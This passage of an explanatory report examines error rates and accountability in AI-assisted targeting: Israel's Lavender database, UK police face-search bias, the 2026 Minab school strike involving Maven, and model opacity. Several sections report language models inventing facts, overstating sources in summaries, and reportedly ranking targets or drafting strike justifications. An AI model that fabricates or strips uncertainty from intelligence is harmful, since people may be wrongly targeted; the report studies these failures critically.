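The Israeli military (IDF) rejected much of this account in a statement the Guardian published in full (*Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, 2024). It said that it had no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. In a longer explanation (2024, last updated in October 2026), the IDF said that an analyst must identify each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also said that its tools make errors less likely.

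Two investigations from December 2024 support parts of each version. The Washington Post's, which the NZ Herald republished, cites three people who confirmed that Lavender gave each person a score for likely membership. It also reports that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or a related system, the Gospel, took from three minutes to five hours, far longer than B.'s 20 seconds. But at the start of the war, the military cut the human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked without corroborating the predictions at all.

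*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, gives a description closer to the military's own. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, including Lavender, that list the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. The amount of checking varied by unit. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him discuss his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

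The scoring seems well supported, since two separate sets of interviews describe it and the 2023 talk describes a tool that works the same way. The 20-second review is less certain as a general practice, and is best read as what some officers did in the first weeks. The military's account is mainly about its written procedures, and could be accurate even if some units ignored them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

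### What "90% accurate" could mean

People who accept the 90% figure could still disagree about how many people the system wrongly listed, because the figure could measure different things. If 90% is the precision, one name in ten is wrong. If the system instead correctly classifies 90% of members and 90% of everyone else in the population of 1,000,000, it would flag 27,000 members and 97,000 other people, so nearly eight names in ten would be wrong. If "accuracy" means the share of the whole population classified correctly, 90% is worse than the 97% that a system would get by flagging nobody.

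Abraham's description suggests that the figure measures precision, because the staff drew their sample from names that Lavender had already selected. That sample cannot be used to estimate how many fighters the system missed. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, 3,700 of them would be wrong. That is about 0.16% of Gaza's population, so a system can have a very low false positive rate and still wrongly select thousands of people.

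There is good reason to doubt that the figure held for the whole list. The staff took the sample at the threshold in use at the time, and a later, lower threshold would have added lower-scoring names. For example, if a list had 20,000 names at 90% precision and a lower threshold added 17,000 names, half of them correct, precision over the full 37,000 would be about 72%, and more than 10,000 names would be wrong. An army would need a new sample each time it moved the threshold, drawn mainly from the newly added names.

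It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham writes in one place that they checked the sample for "affiliation with Hamas" and in another that the remaining 10% were not members of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and clerks, so the two standards could give quite different results for the same names. If the checkers used the loose definition reportedly used in the training data, they would have approved many of the mistakes it caused.

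Sampling error matters less. A result of 90% from a sample of 300 names has a margin of roughly 3 points either way, although on a list of 37,000 that is still more than 1,200 people.

Finally, a strike can be aimed at the wrong person even when the name on the list is right. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. If 90% of the names were right and the phone was with its owner 90% of the time, only 81% of the strikes would be aimed at a member of the group. Checking names against intelligence files would not reveal these additional errors or count the relatives in the house.

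### The UK police database

British police have used a face-search system whose errors a national laboratory measured at several thresholds. It compares images of unknown suspects from CCTV or other cameras with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator and then an investigating officer examine the possible matches, and both must look for other evidence before anyone acts.

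The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software, made by Cognitec, with photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. The researchers searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 custody images, divided evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's own picture was in the database, and without a threshold the software ranked it first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer's picture was not in the database, so any face that scored above the threshold was a false positive. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one wrong face.

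| Threshold | Correct match returned | False positive rate, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds another 1.6% of the people in the database but multiplies the false positive rate by more than ten. Most of that increase comes from searches for Black and Asian people. At 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. The exact ratios are uncertain because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women and the rates for White people are based on very few errors. Still, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

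A false match puts at risk the person whose custody photograph comes up in the results, usually someone of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the CCTV image. How many people in each group this affects also depends on whom the police search for. With a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of searches for each group, the laboratory calculated that Black women would make up 37% of the top-ranked wrong matches and White men 4%. If the searches followed arrest numbers, Black women would make up 9% and White men 29%. White men's share is higher in the second case because far more of the searches are for people who look like them, not because an individual innocent White man is at greater risk.

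Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, but the groups then differed in their rates of missed matches instead of wrong ones. The software returned the correct match for 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black people.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported from internal documents that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the order the following month.

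At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. The forces' complaint was reasonable if many of the lost leads were good ones, but that can't be judged from the number of leads. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 correct matches in every 100. The fall in real searches was much larger, possibly because most of the lost results were false leads, or because real images are so much poorer than the test photographs that the higher threshold also discarded many correct matches. To tell which, the police would have needed to count how many of the earlier leads had turned out to be right.

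The Home Office and the council would not tell the reporters which threshold was in use in December 2025. According to the Home Office, the operational setting returns a true match, if there is one, in more than 99% of searches, which would correspond to a threshold of 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's table. The test's false positive rates also do not apply directly to police work. A database of 19 million images contains many more lookalikes than one of 180,000, which would tend to raise the rates, and poor images could change the scores in ways the test did not measure.

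The Home Office published the test results in December 2025. It said that manual checks reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person and that the police had reissued their training and guidance. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine the system, and that work was expected to start by the end of March 2026. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design", as DIGIT reported. The data protection regulator said it was disappointed that nobody had told it about the problem earlier.

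The government also bought replacement software, made by Idemia, and planned to begin operational tests early in 2026. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers' photographs. Across a wide range of thresholds, the new software returned every correct match and no false ones, for every group. Differences between groups reappeared at stricter thresholds. When the threshold was high enough to lose 5% of correct matches overall, the software found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. With grainy footage, the scores of correct and false matches may not be so far apart, so somebody will still have to choose a threshold for it and check the results.

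Better software had probably been available for some time. The version in the police system dates from 2020, and Cognitec has updated the software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

### Why error rates cannot all be equal

The UK results suggest requiring a system to make errors at the same rate for every group, but when base rates differ, no imperfect system can equalize all three of F (the chance of a wrongful flag), precision and S across groups. People have good reasons to care about different measures. Someone outside the group sought cares about F. A reviewer who has to act on a flag cares about precision. A commander who fears an attack, or a patient who needs extra care, cares about S.

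This follows from the precision formula. Solving it for F gives

F = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × S

If two groups have the same precision and the same S, only the base rate p can differ on the right-hand side, so the group with the higher p must have the higher F.

Suppose a town has two districts, Hill and Harbour, with 10,000 residents each. One in ten people in Hill belongs to an armed group, and three in ten in Harbour do. In each district, the system flags 80% of the members, and 80% of the people it flags are members.

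| | Hill | Harbour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Members | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Members flagged | 800 | 2,400 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 200 | 600 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Share of others wrongly flagged (F) | 2.2% | 8.6% |

A flag is equally reliable in both districts, but a civilian in Harbour is almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. To bring F in Harbour down to 2.2%, the system could wrongly flag only about 156 people there. If it still found 2,400 members, its flags would be 94% right in Harbour and 80% right in Hill, so a reviewer would have to trust a Harbour flag more than a Hill flag. If precision instead stayed at 80%, the system could flag only about 620 members in Harbour and would miss nearly four-fifths of them. A deployer cannot choose freely among these results, because moving a threshold changes S, F and precision together. The conflict disappears only if the base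 rates are equal or the system makes no false positives.

Suppliers and deployers can use the equation as a limited excuse. A difference in F between two groups does not by itself prove that the software is worse at judging one of them or that anyone intended harm. When base rates differ, an imperfect system cannot meet a critic's demand for equal precision, equal F and equal S.

The old software in the UK tests was much worse at telling some people's faces apart. The laboratory measured false positives only in searches where no correct match existed, so differences in how often each group commits crimes, or appears in the police records, could not have produced the disparity. The replacement did far better on the same photographs, so the disparity cannot be excused as mathematically unavoidable.

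The equation also does not justify errors of any particular size. If better evidence raised precision to 95% in both districts and the system still found 80% of members, F would fall to 0.5% in Hill and 1.8% in Harbour. Civilians in Harbour would still face almost four times the risk of those in Hill, but their risk would be much lower than before. A deployer could also require stronger corroboration before acting on any flag, which would protect more people in the district with more false positives.

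The base rates may also be wrong. Suppose Harbour really has 1,000 members, like Hill, and intelligence staff wrongly recorded 2,000 other residents as members because they watched the district more closely. If the system flags those 2,000 at the same rate as real members, only 800 of its 3,000 flags in Harbour are right. Its true precision there is 27%, but a test against the staff's records would still give 80%.

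## Out-of-date records and the Minab school strike

A wrong record can lead to a strike even when no score is uncertain and no threshold is badly set. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite wing of Iran's military. By 2026 it had been a school for years, but the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site.

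The best-supported death toll is about 156, of whom 120 or slightly more were children. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, gives the most recent detailed count: 120 pupils, 26 staff members, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, 156 people in all. Amnesty International gives the same total and the same number of children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Iranian Red Crescent gave a higher total of 175, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, which would make 182. But Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* uses 168 for everyone who died, so some reports may have mistaken an early total for the number of children.

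The missiles seem to have hit their intended targets. A Reuters investigation, published in TimesLIVE's *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026), found that the school and at least six buildings in the neighbouring compound were the only places hit within 5 km over three days, which suggests that planners chose each of them. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact" and that the strike may have been a war crime.

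### An unpublished inquiry

In March, Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered an investigation led by an Air Force general from outside the command. The general submitted a report in April, and Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. ABC Color reported on 27 November that the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility.

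The evidence is therefore of uneven quality. Anyone can examine the satellite images and the archived copy of the school's website. Video shows a Tomahawk hitting the base next door, and the US is the only country in the war that uses them. Palantir has stated its position on the record. But what the public knows about events inside the military comes almost entirely from unnamed officials. They are the source for the analyst's ignored note, the site's passage through Maven, the warnings that commanders set aside and the absence of a civilian-harm review. Several newsrooms have reported parts of this story, which makes it more credible, though they may share some sources. In a letter to Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asks why the school stayed on the target list for years after the analyst's note. The letter cites public reporting for the note, so it does not independently confirm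 it.

### The building and its record

Satellite images reviewed by the New York Times show that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. Based on the images, the Washington Post, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the wall to 2015. Bloomberg's analysis found that the walls and entrances appeared complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and play markings. The school also had a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing.

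At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019 while examining possible targets in Iran, according to Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The tool was not linked to the military's official database for developing targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but none updated the database.

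That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said it had "long-standing deficiencies". The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, but the change is years behind schedule, and targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as authoritative. At least two tools in which analysts record remarks about images have historically had no connection to MIDB, so an analyst could record a correct observation in one of them while the error remained in MIDB.

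Old images do not fully explain the strike. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used imagery that nobody had updated in seven years. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the painted playground were already visible. A newer photograph would have helped, but somebody also had to check whether the building's classification was still right. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both databases, had concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles, and had not made Iran's navy a top priority.

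Reports also differ on what the record contained. Bloomberg's sources describe a naval facility. According to Newser, the Washington Post's sources said that the building was categorized as a factory and that somebody may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. Both descriptions could come from different parts of the same record. If the second is right, however, age was not the only problem, because even a recently updated file could contain a mix-up between two neighbouring buildings.

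### From the database to the first day's targets

The compound was probably what the military calls a deliberate target, one that staff select in advance and keep on a list in case of war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list that the US has built up over decades. According to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official said that after a site enters the database, it may go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike. If so, the safety of such a list depends on the checks just before an attack.

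In late February, the administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and the IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list of targets. Bloomberg's fullest account of what followed, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, relies on officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but Maven reduced much of the work to several minutes. The officials did not explain whether the software ranked the school highly, a planner chose it, or both.

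At least four checks could have caught the mistake after that:

- **Newer images.** When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify them with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Nobody has explained publicly why this failed.
- **Warnings about old data.** CNN's sources said that the targeting databases flagged some Iranian records as out of date and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway.
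- **Target vetting.** Commanders can order an extra review of the intelligence behind a target. One former intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this step on the opening day of a campaign, but it is optional, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it remains unclear whether Central Command ordered it.
- **Civilian-harm review.** No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site.

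The warnings are the most serious of these reports because they imply that commanders knew the general risk. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites two sources who said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike. A Bulgarian account of CNN's reporting, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, adds that a flagged site needed a senior officer's approval to go on the strike list. If that is right, the safeguard worked as designed, and the failure was in how people used it.

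The commanders have a partial defence. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. If a large share of the list carried the same warning, commanders could not have used it to identify which building was now a school. Analysts reportedly refreshed mobile and higher-threat targets first, which makes some sense because a missile launcher can move within hours. But a building's use can also change, and correct coordinates do not protect against that.

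### The missing civilian-harm review

The Pentagon began a programme in 2022 to reduce civilian deaths, after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians the year before. Its teams worked with commanders to confirm that targets were military and helped compile no-strike lists that included schools, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. About 200 people had once worked on it. People with direct knowledge of the cuts told Bloomberg that several teams together lost roughly 90% of their staff, leaving fewer than 20.

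Central Command's own team reportedly shrank from ten people to one. Hvylya, citing The Economist, says that it operates at a third of its former strength. Both could be true at different times, since Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts. Officials from the inquiry said that there was no review partly because of the staff shortage and partly because leaders had decided not to involve the remaining staff in planning and operations. These reviews had become routine but were never mandatory.

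It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school, and the officials did not know either. It would have depended on what the reviewers looked at. MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, so a school that it recorded as a military building could easily be missing from the list of protected sites. A reviewer who only compared the two lists would have found no conflict. But these teams also mapped a target's civilian surroundings and estimated how many civilians were present, and anyone who did that carefully in Minab would very likely have noticed a playground.

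### People or software?

In March, the people who spoke to reporters mostly blamed humans rather than AI. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, pointed to the thousands of staff who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information and even an internet search might have revealed the school. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error.

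The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a close precedent. The CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the embassy as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the air strike killed three Chinese citizens. That error also combined a wrong record with a recipient who trusted it, and it involved no system like Maven.

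By September, officials directly involved in the inquiry were saying that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. They named this as one cause alongside the outdated intelligence, the rushed planning and the staff cuts. The two accounts mostly explain different failures. As the March sources said, people put the wrong classification in the database and failed to correct it. Reliance on Maven may help to explain why nobody caught the error in February 2026.

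The September account still weakens the claim that AI had nothing to do with the strike. But no published evidence shows that a model misidentified the school in an image, or that a language model proposed it as a target. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas the New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Neither outlet connects Claude to the school. The inquiry officials describe something closer to an omission, in which staff trusted the software to make a check that it apparently did not make. Such misplaced trust is a form of automation bias.

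None of these sources is neutral. Officials in the command have a reason to put some of the blame on software, and Palantir has a commercial reason to reject that blame. The September officials probably know the most, because they took part in the inquiry and spoke when it was nearly complete, but outsiders cannot check their account until the Pentagon publishes the report. Named experts have placed the main responsibility on the command. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the images and data a targeting officer first receives are "just the start".

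### What users expected Maven to check

Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the underlying data or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the information in Maven. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

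The inquiry officials could not say where the expectation came from, but one possible source is the display. Maven's single map may show a building's old classification next to recent satellite images. Unless the software prominently shows the age of each item, old information can look current.

CNN's report of warnings also raises the possibility that people who handled the target later never saw them. The sources place the warnings in the targeting databases and the platform for developing targets, and the accounts do not establish that every Maven user could see them. If a senior officer cleared a warning early on, people who handled the target later might have assumed that the record was sound, in which case the command's check for old data would have misled them.

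Palantir's statement may be entirely correct about the contract, but perhaps nobody checked the data. The government was responsible for checking it, and some of its staff thought the software was doing so. Preventing this misunderstanding was mainly the deployer's job, since Central Command trained and supervised the users. But several former senior officers work for Palantir, some of them inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, where they keep the software running. Whether they knew what users expected of the software is important, but not publicly known.

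After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or for facts that would rule it out. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. In June the Pentagon announced a project to run similar checks with AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task on their own. Some targeting experts hope that software will compare target records with public sources such as Google Maps and pass any conflict to a person. Palantir's additions suggest that such a check was feasible earlier, though they do not prove that the company had a duty to provide it then.

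The accuracy of the new checks is unknown. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains five civilian buildings with wrong records, and the software catches 80% of such mistakes but wrongly flags 5% of the other targets. It would flag four of the five buildings, along with about 50 correctly recorded targets. Staff could examine those 54 cases by hand in a day or two, so the check would be worth having. But it would miss the fifth civilian building, and users who believed that Maven had cleared the list might review it less carefully than before.

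The military may also have made it harder for its own people to learn from the strike. Cohen reports that Central Command restricted the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers, and that by early July nobody had ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. In July, Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had cut civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database, and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

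### Which single changes might have stopped it?

The inquiry officials described an accumulation of small failures, so any one of several changes could have prevented the strike. Some are technical, but most of those would also have needed a person to act on the result.

| Change | Kind | Why it might still have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Link the analyst's tool to the target database | Technical | Somebody still had to read the 2019 note and correct the record |
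| Compare each target automatically with public maps and listings | Technical | A hurried reviewer could dismiss the alert |
| Block any strike that relies on an old record until somebody rechecks it | A command rule that software can enforce | The person rechecking could miss the change too |
| Require a fresh look at current images of every building | Organisational | Earlier reviewers had already missed the school |
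| Require a civilian-harm review | Organisational | Reviewers might have relied on the same database |
| Shorten the first day's list or allow more time | A command decision | Staff might not have spent the extra time on this site |

Linking the databases would have taken effect earliest, and seven years was more than enough time to act on one note. Linking them would not have helped with a building that no analyst had noticed. Automatically comparing records with public sources would also cover such buildings, provided the sources showed them, as they did this school.

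Adding another human review may not prevent this kind of error, because reviewers who start from the same record tend to make the same mistake. Several people reviewed this building after 2019 without correcting the record. A further review would have needed a different starting point, such as asking reviewers to identify the building before showing them how the database classified it.

The block on old records is probably the most promising single change. According to CNN's sources, the system already identified the records that needed checking, so the military needed a rule that commanders could not waive for the sake of speed, not a better model or a lucky observation. But updating records can take a long time. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence staff took more than a year to update several thousand targets there. A strict block in February 2026 would have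 meant dropping many sites from the first day's list or starting the war later, and the warnings were reportedly ignored to avoid that kind of delay.

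## Opaque models and untraceable recommendations

An analyst's correct note about the Minab school never reached the target database, and later reviewers could not easily find out what evidence supported the building's classification as military. The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that confidence in that classification stayed high through reviews by imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders.

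A system is opaque to people who cannot find out how it got from its inputs to a recommendation. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that this depends partly on who is asking. An engineer may understand a program that a soldier cannot. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists several sources of opacity, including missing documents and trade secrets. For tracing errors, it is most useful to distinguish secrecy (somebody withholds the method), complexity (nobody can state why the model gave this score) and lost provenance (the sources behind a recommendation are no longer attached to it).

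### Secrecy, complexity and lost provenance

Secrecy is a kind of opacity that whoever holds the information can end by sharing it. A supplier may refuse to reveal how it trained a model because competitors would copy it, and an army may classify test results because an enemy could exploit them. A reviewer who doesn't know that the model failed its tests in snow has no reason to distrust it when there is snow on the ground. After a strike, secrecy can also keep outsiders from learning whether software was used at all. Maven's role in the 2019 attack that maimed Barakat became public only in 2026, and Shabibi notes that the Pentagon never released the results of its second review of that attack.

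A model would still be hard to understand even if its supplier published everything about it. A large model combines millions or billions of learned numbers, and Wood and Rebera explain that not even its developers can reliably follow how an input led to an output. Developers may also retrain a model within weeks, before anyone has finished studying the previous version. The reviewer misses cases where the model gives a good-looking answer for a bad reason, such as correctly marking a tank only because of the sand around it.

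An investigator can examine a complex model more thoroughly than a reviewer can, provided somebody kept the image and the exact version of the model. Suppose the software gave a farm truck a score of 0.91 as a launcher. The investigator can replace the sand in the picture with grass and run the model again. If the score drops to 0.30, the sand was probably responsible, and the fault lies in the training images. This test may be enough to show what needs fixing and who should fix it, even though it does not explain the whole model.

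Losing the record of where evidence came from makes it look stronger or newer than it is. Suppose three reports support a target, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the reports are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. If two of them copied the third, the chance is 20%. A reviewer who sees three entries without their origins cannot tell these cases apart. Later, an investigator may establish that the target was wrong but not which source, model or person introduced the mistake.

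People disagree about how much a model's complexity matters. Wood and Rebera argue that users with good judgement and some basic knowledge of a system can use it responsibly without understanding its inner workings. In their example, software flags a man as a threat, and a guard checks the video and sees that he is unarmed. Human analysts cannot fully explain their own judgements either. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, take the stricter view that models whose reasoning nobody can examine are ill-suited to military decisions.

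The guard example works because the decisive fact is visible in the video. Wood and Rebera's argument is therefore persuasive for objects, but it is much weaker for judgements about people, because a fact such as membership of an armed group is not visible.

### Errors that people rarely make

Opaque models make some mistakes that a reviewer may not think to look for, such as relying on an irrelevant cue that happened to predict the label. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on X-rays from two American institutions. About 34% of the patients at one had pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other. They found that a model could identify an image's institution almost perfectly, so it could score well partly by recognising the hospital.

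The model had a 93% chance of ranking a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it on new images from the same two institutions, and an 82% chance on images from a third. A radiologist may also consider how common pneumonia is at a hospital, but would not confuse that with a sign of disease in the lungs.

Another such mistake is a confident answer about something unfamiliar. Many classifiers convert raw scores into percentages. With two categories, launcher and truck, and raw scores a and b, the usual formula is

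probability of launcher = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The two percentages always add up to 100, so the formula cannot produce "neither" as a result. If the model was never trained on combine harvesters and gives one raw scores of 4 and 1, the screen will show a launcher with 95% confidence. A person would be more likely to admit to never having seen such a machine. This is one way a program can be as overconfident as the Air Force's was in 2021. Developers can add a category for unknown objects, but they have to guess what kinds the model will encounter.

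Language models can also invent facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that common tests encourage this, because a lucky guess earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing. In an example OpenAI published that year from its own models, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of a set of factual questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, but answered almost the same share correctly. People often sound unsure when they guess. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) warn that a language model's wrong answers come in the same fluent prose as its right ones, so an untrained operator will struggle to tell them apart.

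A summary can mislead by leaving out the uncertainty in its source, even if it invents nothing. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to make broader claims than the research supported, and asking the models for accuracy did not solve the problem. The models tested are now old, and the study covered scientific papers, so its findings may not hold for newer models or for intelligence reports.

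The same fault could still be serious in targeting. An informant of unknown reliability may report that a building "possibly" housed fighters last year, and a summary may describe it as a building used by fighters. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the doubt and staff summarise the summary twice more, the final version has about a 73% chance of including it.

### Language models in targeting systems

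The public evidence on what language models do inside Maven comes mostly from unnamed sources, and the accounts differ. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported, citing two people familiar with the system, that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds a claim from the Guardian that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) states, without attribution, that Claude itself ranks the targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

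Other reporters describe a smaller role for Claude. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes it as an add-on that connects Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. Officials cited by The New York Times similarly said that Claude helps to identify "points of interest". But in May, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cited multiple sources who said that tools like Claude had flagged potential targets for commanders.

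The claim that Maven as a whole ranks targets is reasonably well supported. How much of the ranking Claude does is unclear, and part of the disagreement may be about terminology. If a language model picks points of interest out of thousands of reports, it influences which places become targets, even if another program or a person nominates them. The claim about legal justifications is much less certain, because the Guardian's version concerns Palantir's system and the more specific version about Claude has no visible source.

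Some claims are stronger than the evidence supports. Küsters and Conradie wrote in April that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude had identified the Minab school as a target. Their footnote cites a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline says that AI "got the blame" for the bombing and that the truth is more worrying. The officials who later described the Pentagon's inquiry did not publicly report such a finding.

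If software drafts legal justifications, a lawyer should not treat the draft as a separate check on the target. A draft based on the same database entry as the recommendation will repeat any mistake in that entry. If the database lists a school as a naval building, the software could write a well-argued paragraph on why naval buildings are lawful targets.

There is also little public evidence on how good the rankings are. In exercises in late 2023, Central Command tried an AI recommendation engine. Schuyler Moore, the command's technology chief, said in Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* (2024) that it "frequently fell short" of humans in proposing the order of attack or the best weapon. Today's models are far more capable, but no comparable result for them appears to be public.

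### Do explanations expose wrong answers?

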